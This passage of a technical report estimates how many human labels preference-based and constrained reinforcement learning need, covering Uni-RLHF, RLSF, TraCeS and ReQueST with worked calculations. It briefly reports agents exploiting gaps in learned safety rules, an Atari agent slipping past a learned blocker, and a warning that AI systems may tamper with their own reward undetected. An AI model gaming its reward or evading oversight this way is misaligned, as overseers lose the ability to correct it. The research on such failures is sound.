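Researchers still often answer the queries themselves, as in S-EPOA and LEMUR, though the LEMUR paper calls for a larger study with independent participants.

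Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected the largest set of outside labels, in *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about 100 crowd workers, aged 18 to 45 with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, to label clips for 30 tasks. The labels cover about 15 million steps, or 500,000 per task, which is over three times PEBBLE's largest locomotion budget (own calculation).

Before starting, workers read a task description and five example judgments with detailed explanations. The researchers also included pairs with known expert answers and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They tested this procedure on a left turn in a driving simulator, with five sets of crowd labels on 100 clips each. The examples and the filter both raised accuracy, and agreement with the experts reached 98%. The 98% covers only the labels left after filtering, so it overstates the accuracy of all the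 labels the researchers paid for.

Yuan and colleagues compared crowd labels with scripted ones by training reward models on each and using them with three standard algorithms for learning from stored data. The table gives average scores over nine locomotion datasets, with three runs each. The transformer is a reward network that processes a clip as a sequence instead of scoring each step separately.

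| Algorithm and reward network | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, step by step | 73.7 | 73.3 | 81.6 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 | 81.6 |
| CQL, step by step | 50.9 | 50.1 | 78.3 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 | 78.3 |
| TD3BC, step by step | 74.8 | 51.9 | 76.5 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 | 76.5 |

Crowd labels matched scripted ones with IQL, but with TD3BC they were 23 points worse or 8 points better, depending on the network. The same labels can therefore appear nearly perfect or quite poor, so no single value of $\eta$ fits them.

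The close match with IQL is also weaker evidence than it seems, because agents can do well on some of these datasets, especially the Hopper ones, even with a wrong reward. On the three Cheetah datasets, which are a better test, agents trained with IQL and the step-by-step network scored 1 to 5 points lower with crowd labels than with scripted ones.

Luu and colleagues collected labels for four Meta-World datasets from four people without a robotics background. Their video-matching method averaged 67.2 with these labels and 67.6 with scripted ones (own calculation), over five runs. On two Walker datasets, it scored 7 and 17 points lower with human labels from an earlier study than with scripted labels. Manipulation clips may be easier to judge because people can see whether a drawer is open, while gait quality is a matter of degree. However, two of the four Meta-World rows have the same scripted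 score and the same standard deviations, so one may contain a copying error.

The students in the RIME study disagreed with the hand-written backflip reward on nearly 40% of pairs, but probably not all of this disagreement was random error. If it had all been random, their 100 answers would have carried at most three bits of information in total (own calculation), hardly enough to teach the agents the flips they learned. Agreement with a scripted teacher is therefore a poor measure of a judge's reliability. Showing the judge some pairs twice would measure it better.

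### Costs that published counts leave out

Researchers can try several settings and keep the one that scores best, because a scripted teacher uses no human time and they can score the results with the true reward. Lee and colleagues optimised all settings separately for each B-Pref environment. For the PPO method on Meta-world, they chose from four intervals between sessions and five session sizes. Trying all 20 combinations with 10,000 human answers each would take 222 hours at four seconds an answer (own calculation). Park and colleagues used the stricter of SURF's two confidence thresholds only for Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah. Someone teaching a new behaviour has no such score for comparing the thresholds, so they would have to train an agent with each and watch the results.

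PEBBLE's success rate on Hammer is 37% with a standard deviation of 45 points across five runs, so some runs probably succeeded and others failed almost completely. If 40% of runs succeed, a person needs 2.5 runs on average to get one that works (own calculation). Some labels can be reused in the next run, but they apply to the old agent's behaviour. B-Pref reports the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of runs. This makes comparisons between methods more reliable but hides the failures that someone with a single run needs to know about.

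Someone has to settle the criteria before judges give their first answer, as in 2017. Under the S-EPOA instructions, judges look first at whether Walker is upright, then at its speed, and settle close cases by distance. Yuan and colleagues also wrote examples with explanations, prepared expert answers for checking, and revised the task descriptions when they noticed recurring problems.

In the RIME setup, the program saves the clips and pauses training until a person has labeled them. A budget of 10,000 labels in sessions of 50 means 200 interruptions, each with about three minutes of work (own calculation). The judge has to stay available between sessions, or training stalls. Yuan and colleagues let the agent keep training while people label. Their Walker learned repeated front flips from 200 human answers, with the reward model updating after every 50 new labels. The drawback is that some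 answers arrive after the agent's behavior has changed.

### A checklist for reading a reported budget

- **Who answered?** For a program, divide the count by an efficiency of 0.5 as a starting point, and by less if judges are likely to be wrong more than one time in ten. For the authors, expect newcomers to need more answers.
- **How long were the clips?** Compare labelled steps as well as queries, and allow at least enough time per answer to watch both clips.
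- **What did the agent have before the first query?** Look for labels from earlier tasks, recordings and pretrained models.
- **How well does the agent do without any answers?** This matters most with stored data.
- **What budgets did the researchers test?** If the smallest one worked, the true requirement may be lower. If only the largest worked, there is no margin for human error.
- **How many runs failed?** A large standard deviation next to a middling average suggests that a second or third run may be necessary.
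- **Do the settings differ between tasks?** If so, find out how the researchers chose them, and add the cost of choosing them without a true reward.
- **Which answers did they count?** Skipped pairs, practice answers and labels removed by a quality filter all take a judge's time.
- **How many sessions were there?** Multiply them by the time a judge spends waiting, unless labelling and training ran in parallel.

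## Labels needed to learn a safety constraint

Teaching an agent a safety constraint takes a different kind of label than teaching it a goal, and often much more of a judge's time. Experiments in simulated control have used from 320 labels on whole episodes to 7.9 million labels on single steps to teach rules such as a speed limit, a boundary or a set of obstacles. In the experiment that used 320 labels, the learner already had the formula for the rule and had to learn only one number in it.

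### A limit instead of a penalty

A designer can discourage unsafe behaviour with a penalty in the reward function, but must choose its size. If the penalty is too small, the agent still behaves unsafely to finish faster, and if it is too large, the agent may hardly move. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, penalised a simulated car by 1 point for leaving the road or driving backwards and by 100 points for a collision. A car trained on this reward alone still broke the safety rules much more often than one with a separate limit on unsafe steps.

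The constrained Markov decision process provides such a limit. Besides the reward, it has a cost function, which usually gives 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one. The agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ J^R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J^R$ is the expected total reward under policy $\pi$, $J^C$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. Leaving aside discounting, a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

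Many algorithms solve this by adjusting the penalty during training. They maximise $J^R-\lambda(J^C-d)$ and, after each round, add $\eta(J^C-d)$ to the penalty weight $\lambda$, keeping it at or above zero. With a limit $d$ of 25 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.15 per round when the agent averages 40 unsafe steps and falls by 0.05 when it averages 20 (own calculation). The designer only has to choose the limit, and can keep the same cost function when the task changes.

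Someone still has to write the cost function. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. This may be fine at low speed but unacceptable at high speed or in bad weather, so a fixed penalty for time outside the lane would be wrong in many situations. A person watching the drive could still judge whether it was acceptable.

### What a safety label adds to a comparison

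Comparisons between episodes aren't enough to locate a safety limit. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps, a judge would correctly prefer an episode with 30 to one with 60, even though both exceed the limit. Labelling each episode as safe or unsafe helps locate it by showing which episodes exceed it.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat such a label as a comparison with an imaginary episode that lies exactly on the limit. If that episode has a learned cost of 0, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

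$$\hat P(\text{safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C}},$$

where $\hat C$ is the learned cost of the episode being judged. Their method, PbCRL, uses both kinds of feedback. For each pair of episodes, the judge says which is better and whether each one is safe, so one query contains three answers.

A model can rank and classify every episode correctly and still misjudge a policy, because the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose a policy produces four episodes with costs of 0, 0, 10 and 110. Their average is 30, which breaks a limit of 25. A model that learned costs of 0, 0, 10 and 40 would order the episodes correctly and put each on the right side of the limit, but its average would be 12.5, so training would accept the policy (own calculation). Such long tails are common because one collision often leads to others. The Bradley-Terry model tends to learn more symmetric costs and so underestimates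 the average.

PbCRL counters this with a "dead zone" that pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes above a margin $\delta$ rather than just above 0. For an unsafe episode with a learned cost of 1, increasing the margin from 0 to 2 raises the gradient from 0.27 to 0.73 (own calculation). The paper proves that this gives the learned costs a heavier tail, though not that the tail matches the true one. A margin that is too large would presumably make the agent overcautious.

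A safety label also carries little information when nearly all the answers are the same. If 95% of episodes are safe, an answer carries 0.29 bits on average, and if every episode is unsafe, it carries none (own calculation). Judges therefore need to see both safe behaviour and violations, which means the agent has to be allowed to commit violations.

### RLSF: finding the unsafe steps in a segment

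Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), learns an unknown cost function when the limit on cost is known. After each round of practice, the judge reviews some of the agent's episodes, cut into segments, and marks a segment as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. A neural network then learns to classify single steps as safe or unsafe, and the agent trains under the resulting costs.

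A segment is safe only if all its steps are safe, so the natural model multiplies the probabilities of the steps:

$$p(\text{segment safe})=\prod_t p(s_t,a_t).$$

This product shrinks toward zero as segments get longer. If the network gives each step a 99% probability of being safe, the product is 0.37 for a 100-step segment and about 0.00004 for a 1,000-step episode (own calculation). An unsafe label on that episode then barely changes the network, which already predicts that label, while a safe label produces a huge correction. When Chirra and colleagues trained on this product directly, the gradients vanished or exploded.

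RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. With $y=1$ for a safe segment and $y=0$ for an unsafe one, the surrogate loss is

$$L=-\mathbb E\Big[y\sum_t\log p(s_t,a_t)+(1-y)\sum_t\log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Many of these labels are wrong, since most steps in an unsafe segment may be harmless. The method relies on harmless steps also appearing in safe segments. If a state and action appear $n_g$ times in safe segments and $n_b$ times in unsafe ones, the best estimate is

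$$p^*=\frac{n_g}{n_g+n_b},$$

and RLSF marks the step as unsafe if this is below one half.

A harmless state on the way to an obstacle might appear 30 times in safe segments and 50 times in unsafe ones. Its score would be 30/80 = 0.375, so RLSF would wrongly mark it as unsafe. Twenty more appearances in safe segments would correct the mistake (own calculation). Shorter segments would also help, and single-step labels would eliminate the problem.

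### The guarantee and its coverage assumption

An unsafe state never appears in a correctly labelled safe segment, so its score is 0 and RLSF always marks it as unsafe. The learned cost can therefore be too high but never too low. Chirra and colleagues use this to prove that any policy within the limit under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost.

The proof assumes that every state has received feedback. For a state that no judge has seen, both counts are zero and the estimate is undefined. In continuous control, an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice. The guarantee therefore applies more to an ideal table of counts than to the trained network, which has to generalise from similar states and can do so wrongly.

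RLSF also needs correct labels. If an unsafe state appears once in an unsafe segment and twice in segments that a judge mistakenly labeled safe, its score is 0.67 and RLSF classifies it as safe (own calculation).

An agent that wrongly considers a state unsafe avoids it, so it never collects the feedback that would correct the mistake. If it wrongly considers a state safe, it goes there, and the judge can correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason agents became too cautious when the program kept only about two rounds of feedback.

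To cover more states with fewer labels, RLSF has the judge label only episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states. It turns each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share, and counts a state as novel if its code has not appeared in any labelled episode. Fewer episodes are selected as the agent's behaviour settles. In a test with three runs, this rule used roughly 1,950 labelled episodes and beat random and entropy-based selection, which used 2,000 each. The code makes the coverage assumption more practical, but a dangerous state can share its code with harmless ones that the judge has already seen.

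### How many labels RLSF used

A script that knew the true cost gave all the answers. The table shows the average number of episodes it judged for each task.

| Task | What the agent must avoid | Episodes shown | Steps per label | Labels (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | crossing either of two boundaries | 890 | 500 | 890 |
| Car Circle | crossing either of two boundaries | 1,063 | 500 | 1,063 |
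| Blocked Swimmer | going too far to the right | 647 | 1,000 | 647 |
| Biased Pendulum | going too far to the left | 3,939 | 1,000 | 3,939 |
| Hopper | speeding | 1,925 | 1,000 | 1,925 |
| HalfCheetah | speeding | 4,113 | 1,000 | 4,113 |
| Walker2d | speeding | 4,170 | 1,000 | 4,170 |
| Point Goal | hitting obstacles | 7,892 | 1 | 7.9 million |
| Car Goal | hitting obstacles | 3,867 | 1 | 3.9 million |
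| Point Push | hitting obstacles | 6,409 | 1 | 6.4 million |
| Car Push | hitting obstacles | 3,368 | 1 | 3.4 million |
| Driving, blocked road | speeding, leaving the road, getting too close to cars | 6,242 | 1 | 624,000 |
| Driving, two lanes | the same | 2,912 | 1 | 291,000 |
| Driving, lane change | the same | 3,511 | 1 | 351,000 |

The single-step labels were necessary because contact with an obstacle is so brief that a label on the whole episode does little to show when it happened. In the driving tasks, the untrained car was so unsafe that nearly every long segment would have had the same label.

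Labeling whole episodes requires fewer answers, but the judge still has to watch each episode. At 40 steps a second, the fastest playback in the 2017 experiments, a 1,000-step episode lasts 25 seconds, while judging a pair of clips takes three to five seconds. At that speed, watching the episodes in the HalfCheetah budget would take 29 hours and those in the Point Goal budget 55, not counting pauses to mark the unsafe steps (own calculation).

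On HalfCheetah, RLSF agents broke the speed limit on 0.06% of steps and earned 76% as much reward as the best run that used the true cost (own calculation). On Point Goal, they averaged a cost of 35, under the limit of 40, and earned 94% as much (own calculation). On Car Goal, they slightly exceeded the limit, at 41, but so did the agent that knew the true cost. In 7 of the 11 tasks outside driving, the average RLSF run reached about 80% of the performance of the best known-cost run. This is a demanding comparison because RLSF's average includes its bad runs.

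### Reusing a learned cost on another robot

A cost function that depends only on the robot's surroundings can work for a different robot without new labels. Chirra and colleagues trained one with Point, a simple robot that turns and drives, and excluded measurements of the robot's own movement from the function's inputs. They then used the function, unchanged, to train Doggo, a four-legged robot, from scratch, and averaged the results over three runs.

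| Task | Measure | True cost | Cost learned with Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doggo Circle | Reward | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Doggo Circle | Unsafe steps | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Doggo Goal | Reward | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Doggo Goal | Cost (limit 40) | 40.9 | 37.3 |

Doggo stayed at least as safe with the learned cost function as with the true one but earned 17% to 26% less reward (own calculation), which is consistent with the learned function erring towards caution. A second robot on the same task therefore needs no new labels. The method can't transfer rules about the robot's body, such as a limit on joint speed, and the labels cover only places that the first robot reached.

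### TraCeS: learning from accepted and rejected episodes

RLSF must be given a limit on unsafe behaviour. TraCeS learns without being given either this limit or the cost function. Its judge accepts or rejects each episode, and can also give verdicts at checkpoints. Once an episode has broken the safety constraint, it stays rejected, whatever the agent does next.

A network with a memory of the episode predicts the probability that it is still acceptable. Each step multiplies this probability by a factor between 0 and 1:

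$$\hat P(\text{acceptable after } T \text{ steps})=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat P_t^{\Delta}.$$

If the probability goes from 0.98 to 0.97 and then to 0.20, the two factors are 0.99 and 0.21, so the second step accounts for nearly all of the drop. The factors again form a long product, but TraCeS adds their logarithms, each floored at −7, and also trains on shorter stretches that end at a checkpoint.

The cost of each step is then the negative logarithm of its factor, which gives 0.01 and 1.58 in the example (own calculation). If the designer wants 90% of episodes to be acceptable, the limit on the average total cost per episode is −log 0.9, or 0.105. This limit is slightly stricter than the 90% requirement. Two episodes with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.8 of being acceptable average exactly 0.9, but their average cost is 0.112, above the limit (own calculation).

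Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 tasks with eight runs each. Four Circle tasks had boundaries, four MuJoCo tasks had speed limits, and four Run tasks required robots to stay inside an avenue. The true limit was always 25 unsafe steps. The table also includes results with labelling capped at 1,000 episodes.

| Task | Episodes labelled | Unsafe steps left | Unsafe steps left, 1,000 episodes | Reward kept, 1,000 episodes (own calculation) |
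|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 5,830 | 16.2 | 23.6 | 96% |
| PointCircle2 | 5,465 | 19.8 | 22.1 | 96% |
| CarCircle1 | 4,005 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 91% |
| CarCircle2 | 4,341 | 11.9 | 22.6 | 99% |
| Ant | 4,657 | 19.5 | 16.3 | 87% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,749 | 22.4 | 21.3 | 88% |
| Hopper | 2,993 | 17.1 | 18.0 | 89% |
| Walker2d | 5,735 | 24.1 | 22.6 | 75% |
| AntRun | 6,521 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 84% |
| BallRun | 2,627 | 24.7 | 24.3 | 91% |
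| CarRun | 8,832 | 23.3 | 21.4 | 100% |
| DroneRun | 3,494 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 96% |

With labels capped at 1,000 episodes, the average stayed under the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode on every task, and the shortage of labels mainly lowered reward. A simpler network that estimated the cost and the limit separately exceeded the limit on 10 of the 12 tasks with the same cap. But an average under the limit still allows some unsafe steps, and individual runs can exceed the limit.

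There were far more labels than episodes, because the script labelled each episode every 20 steps on the MuJoCo and Circle tasks and every 5 on the Run tasks. The full budgets therefore contained between about 53,000 and 353,000 labels, and the capped ones between 20,000 and 50,000 (own calculation). A person could avoid most of this work by marking the moment when an episode becomes unacceptable, since that determines the label at every checkpoint. The label counts exclude the stored, labelled data on which the researchers first trained the network. Without this pretraining, agents still stayed under the limit in a test on four tasks.

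When the script gave only one label at the end of each episode, 5,000 labels were enough on Ant and CarRun. AntRun averaged 26.6 unsafe steps, slightly over the limit, and HalfCheetah averaged 50.8, with very large differences between runs. This four-task test is more relevant than the main results for anyone who hopes to use one label per episode.

### Wrong labels and a human judge

Low and colleagues also reversed some of the checkpoint labels at random, again with 1,000 episodes. The table shows the unsafe steps left.

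| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

The paper describes the method as robust to moderate noise, which fits the results on three of the tasks, but Hopper was already over the limit with 5% wrong labels. The errors were also random, whereas human mistakes probably aren't.

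In a small study, a person judged whether HalfCheetah fell within 150 steps. The agent's only goal was to avoid falling. Each method had three runs, with 100 labelled episodes per run. The judge then watched ten new episodes from each run without knowing which method had produced them. TraCeS agents stayed up in 67% of these episodes, RLSF agents in 50% and agents with the simpler network in 33%. That is 20, 15 and 10 episodes out of 30 (own calculation), so the ranking is tentative, and even the TraCeS agents fell in a third of their episodes. A fall is also easy to see, whereas nobody could reliably tell from a video whether a robot had exceeded a speed limit on 24 steps or on 26.

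TraCeS does not prevent violations during training, so on a physical robot some of the labels would describe real accidents.

### When the form of the rule is known

The number of labels falls sharply if somebody can write the rule and leave only its numbers blank. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the learner formulas such as "always keep the speed below $u$", with $u$ unknown. The method has four steps:

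1. Start with 10 safe and 10 unsafe episodes.
2. Search for the numbers that best separate safe episodes from unsafe ones.
3. Train a policy under the completed rule.
4. Label 50 new episodes, and return to step 2 unless enough of them are safe.

"Enough" meant 90% of the new episodes for the boundaries and the speed limit, and 75% for the hazards. Each case had one formula. A script gave the labels, although the method is meant for a human expert. The table compares the cost per episode at the end of training, averaged over three runs, with the cost for agents that knew the true rule and for agents that had no rule.

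| Task | Unknown numbers | Rounds, on average | Labels (own calculation) | Cost, learned rule | Cost, true rule | Cost, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, two boundaries | 2 | 9 | 470 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 390 |
| Goal, eight hazards | 16 | 17 | 870 | 24.3 | 4.9 | 49 |
| HalfCheetah, one speed limit | 1 | 6 | 320 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 958 |

Even 320 labels is a lot for learning a single number, the speed limit. If the experimenter could choose the top speed of each episode, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the range of possible limits to about a thousandth of its original width (own calculation). Learning the limit took more labels because the episodes came from whatever policy the agent had at the time.

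The learned rules were close to the true ones, but some were too permissive. The learned speed limit was 4% too high, at 3.35 instead of 3.21. One of the two boundaries was too strict and the other slightly too loose. The learned position of one hazard was 0.6 units from its true position. The hazard's radius was only 0.4, so the learned rule treated its real centre as safe (own calculations).

The learned rule for the hazards misclassified only 5.3% of labelled episodes, but agents trained with it had five times the cost of agents trained with the true rule. Agents can exploit gaps in a learned rule just as they exploit errors in a learned reward, so accuracy on labelled episodes poorly predicts the safety of the resulting policy.

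### Safety rules inside ordinary comparisons

Comparisons collected for other purposes may already contain a safety rule. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) consider people who want different things from a robot but all dislike the same unsafe behaviour. They model each person's total reward as a personal reward minus a shared penalty $K$ for each unsafe step. If $K$ is more than $2L$ times the largest personal reward, where $L$ is the number of steps, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. For 50 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, $K$ must exceed 100 (own calculation). A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons would then learn to rank safe behaviour above unsafe.

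The model also learns the majority's other preferences. In one test, a group that preferred standing still to running contributed ten times as many comparisons as the others. The learned reward favoured safe behaviour but overrated standing still, which would hinder a new task that requires running. Lin and Brown therefore use the comparisons to learn a set of skills that people approve of. A second policy combines these skills to earn the new task's reward. In their experiments, this greatly reduced safety costs without any safety labels.

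The reduction in labels depends on people putting safety far above everything else. Someone who accepts a small risk for a faster run does not fit this assumption. Comparisons in which nothing unsafe happens provide no information about the safety constraint.

### The budgets side by side

The next table has a separate column for each of the three kinds of label. Viewing time assumes 40 steps a second and excludes the time to answer. All figures except the episode counts were calculated for this report.

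| Experiment | Episodes shown | Whole-episode labels | Checkpoint labels | Single-step labels | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known formula, HalfCheetah speed | 320 | 320 | – | – | 2 hours |
| Known formula, Circle | 470 | 470 | – | – | 1.6 hours |
| Known formula, Goal | 870 | 870 | – | – | 6 hours |
| RLSF, Point Circle | 890 | 890 | – | – | 3 hours |
| RLSF, HalfCheetah speed | 4,113 | 4,113 | – | – | 29 hours |
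| RLSF, Point Goal | 7,892 | – | – | 7.9 million | 55 hours |
| TraCeS, HalfCheetah speed | 2,749 | – | 137,000 | – | 19 hours |
| TraCeS, same task, capped | 1,000 | – | 50,000 | – | 7 hours |
| TraCeS, same task, end label only | 5,000 | 5,000 | – | – | 35 hours |
| TraCeS, HalfCheetah falls, human judge | 100 | 100 | – | – | 6 minutes |

The HalfCheetah speed rows allow the closest comparison because the same robot learned the same kind of rule. RLSF used about 13 times as many whole-episode labels as the method with a known formula. This ratio only roughly measures the formula's value, because the experiments had different stopping rules and allowed different numbers of violations. TraCeS met its limit with a quarter as many episodes as RLSF, but it needed 50 labels per episode and allowed 25 unsafe steps, where RLSF allowed none. Christiano and colleagues taught the Cheetah robot to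 run with 700 comparisons, or 35 minutes of footage. Teaching it a speed limit took at least two hours of footage, even when the formula was known.

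## Estimating how many safety norms a budget can cover

The experiments on safety constraints taught an agent one rule at a time, or at most a few related ones. A robot that works near people has to follow many safety norms, which are rules about what it must not do while it pursues its task. For example, it shouldn't hit anyone, knock over a glass or overload its motors. The number of norms a feedback budget can cover depends mainly on how often the agent breaks each one where a judge can see it. In 700 comparisons, a judge will almost certainly see a breach that occurs in one clip out of 100, but probably won't see one that occurs in one out of 10,000.

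### Three conditions for learning a norm

Labelled clips can teach a norm only if:

1. some of the clips show a breach, or something close to one,
2. the judge can see it, and
3. the reward model recognises other breaches from those examples.

The torque penalty that Christiano and colleagues removed in 2017 fails the second condition. A video doesn't show torque, so a reward model would learn the norm no better from 7,000 comparisons than from 700. Only changing what the judge sees would help, for example by colouring each joint according to its torque.

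People may be unable to recognise some breaches, however the behaviour is displayed. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) assume that people can recognise unsafe states. They consider this reasonable for tasks of current practical interest, but warn that future AI systems may tamper with their own reward in ways that people can't recognise.

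The clearest example of a failure to generalise comes from a video game. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) watched agents play Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have led to a catastrophe. They then trained a network, the Blocker, to take over from the human. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Agents could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the level.

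The first Blocker prevented the agent's usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote, a position that presumably looked unlike the Blocker's training images. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, but never to zero.

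In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker stopped every attempt to do this, even by an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out that area. A norm that an agent can break in only one visible way is much easier to learn than one it can break in many ways.

### How likely a rare breach is to appear

Suppose that each clip shows a breach with probability $p$, independently of the other clips. The chance that $n$ clips include at least one breach is

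$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a budget of 700 comparisons, the judge sees 1,400 clips. If one clip in 10,000 contains a breach, the chance that the judge sees at least one breach is $1-0.9999^{1400}$, or 13%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, assuming four seconds per comparison (own calculation).

| Clips with a breach | Chance of seeing one in 700 comparisons | Comparisons for a 95% chance | Judging time |
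|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 150 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 1,500 | 1.7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13% | 15,000 | 17 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4% | 150,000 | 166 hours |

Even if a judge sees no breach in 1,400 clips, breaches could still occur in up to about 4% of episodes (own calculation). With 95% confidence, the true breach rate is below about 0.2% per clip, and an episode of 1,000 steps contains twenty 50-step clips.

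These figures assume that the clips are independent samples of the same behaviour, which isn't true in practice. Clips from one episode resemble each other. If the 1,400 clips came in groups of ten near-copies, they would amount to only 140 independent samples, and the bound would rise to about 2%. The agent also changes during training, so early clips are poor evidence about the final policy. PEBBLE's last feedback session on Walker had 280 clips, and finding no breach in that many clips would only bound the breach rate at about 1% (own calculations).

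Query selection can raise or lower the count. Choosing queries on which the reward networks disagree may favour breaches, or it may never select a breach that all the networks score wrongly with high confidence. Pseudo-labels can reinforce a model's errors for the same reason.

### Why information is not the bottleneck

Counting bits gives a much more optimistic estimate. Suppose we have a list of 20 possible norms, each of which either applies or doesn't. Identifying the correct combination out of $2^{20}$, or about a million, takes 20 bits. Each comparison can provide up to one bit, so 20 well-chosen comparisons could be enough, or about 38 if one answer in ten is wrong. At these rates, 700 comparisons could determine which of hundreds of norms apply (own calculation).

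An answer provides that information only if the two clips differ in whether they break the norm. When one clip in 10,000 contains a breach, about one pair in 5,000 does, so 700 comparisons include an average of 0.14 useful pairs (own calculation). For rare breaches, the limit is therefore how often a breach appears in the comparisons, and accurate answers about other pairs can't make up for its absence. The count of 20 bits also assumes that someone has already thought of all 20 norms and can describe them.

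How rarely norms are breached matters more than how many there are, because any clip can show a breach of any norm. If each of 20 norms is breached in one clip in 10,000, a judge needs about 30,000 comparisons for a 95% chance of seeing every norm breached at least once, which is only twice the number for a single norm. If the breaches are ten times rarer, the judge needs ten times as many comparisons (own calculation). These figures are for seeing one breach of each norm, and a network usually needs many more examples.

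### What it costs to collect enough breaches

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human time needed to train a Blocker:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes per observation, $\rho$ is the ratio of all observations to those that show a catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the network has to learn from. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to about four and a half hours.

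The ratio $\rho$ was this low only because the agent was still untrained. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, they would have needed 110 days of continuous watching to collect 120 examples. A norm becomes harder to teach as the agent gets better at following it, although the remaining violations may be the ones that matter after deployment.

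The formula also applies to continuous control. For example, a robot arm might have to sweep objects across a table without knocking over a glass. A labeller takes about four seconds to compare two clips, or about two seconds per clip. If the reward model needs 120 examples, as in Pong, the labelling time depends on how often the arm hits the glass (own calculation).

| Behaviour shown to the judge | Clips per breach | Labelling time |
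|---|---|---|
| Untrained arm, as careless as the Pong agent | 166 | 11 hours |
| Trained arm | 10,000 | 667 hours |
| Clips from a search that finds a breach in every tenth clip | 10 | 40 minutes |

The 667 hours amount to about 17 working weeks for one norm. This estimate may be too low, since 120 examples were enough for about the simplest norm possible, and the labels for Road Runner did not prevent every death.

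Recent work on physical robots aims to reduce the need for human monitoring. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that earlier systems generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It gives these jobs to an intervention agent that learns alongside the robot's policy, but keeps human takeover as a safety backstop, which seems wise given what happened in Road Runner.

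### Asking about imagined behaviour

A judge sees more breaches if the program can invent them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, do this with a method called ReQueST:

1. Record some behaviour, and train a model that predicts how the world responds to actions.
2. Use this model to construct trajectories that would make informative queries.
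3. Ask the judge to mark each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train the reward model on the answers, and return to step 2 until the judge is satisfied.
5. Deploy an agent that plans with both models.

In step 2, the program looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the learned model and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. The program uses four versions of $J$ in turn, which look for uncertain rewards, high predicted rewards, low predicted rewards and unfamiliar states. Queries with low predicted reward collect examples of danger. Queries with high predicted reward are the better test for missed norms, because they show the judge what the model currently considers ideal, and any breach in them is one the model has failed to penalise.

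Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one task, a point had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on real behaviour learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

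The researchers designed this test so that real behaviour would rarely reach the trap, and the state was only a position in a square. ReQueST did best there with $\lambda = 0$, which let the program place the point anywhere. In a car-racing game with camera images, strictly realistic trajectories worked best. For a robot with dozens of joints, many invented states would be physically impossible or make no sense to a judge. A search would therefore have to stay close to what the learned model can predict, and could miss dangers outside that range.

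### Imagined behaviour with human labellers

Rahtz and colleagues tested the idea again with human contractors in a first-person, three-dimensional environment. The agent moved and turned with continuous actions and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it could fall off the edge of the arena.

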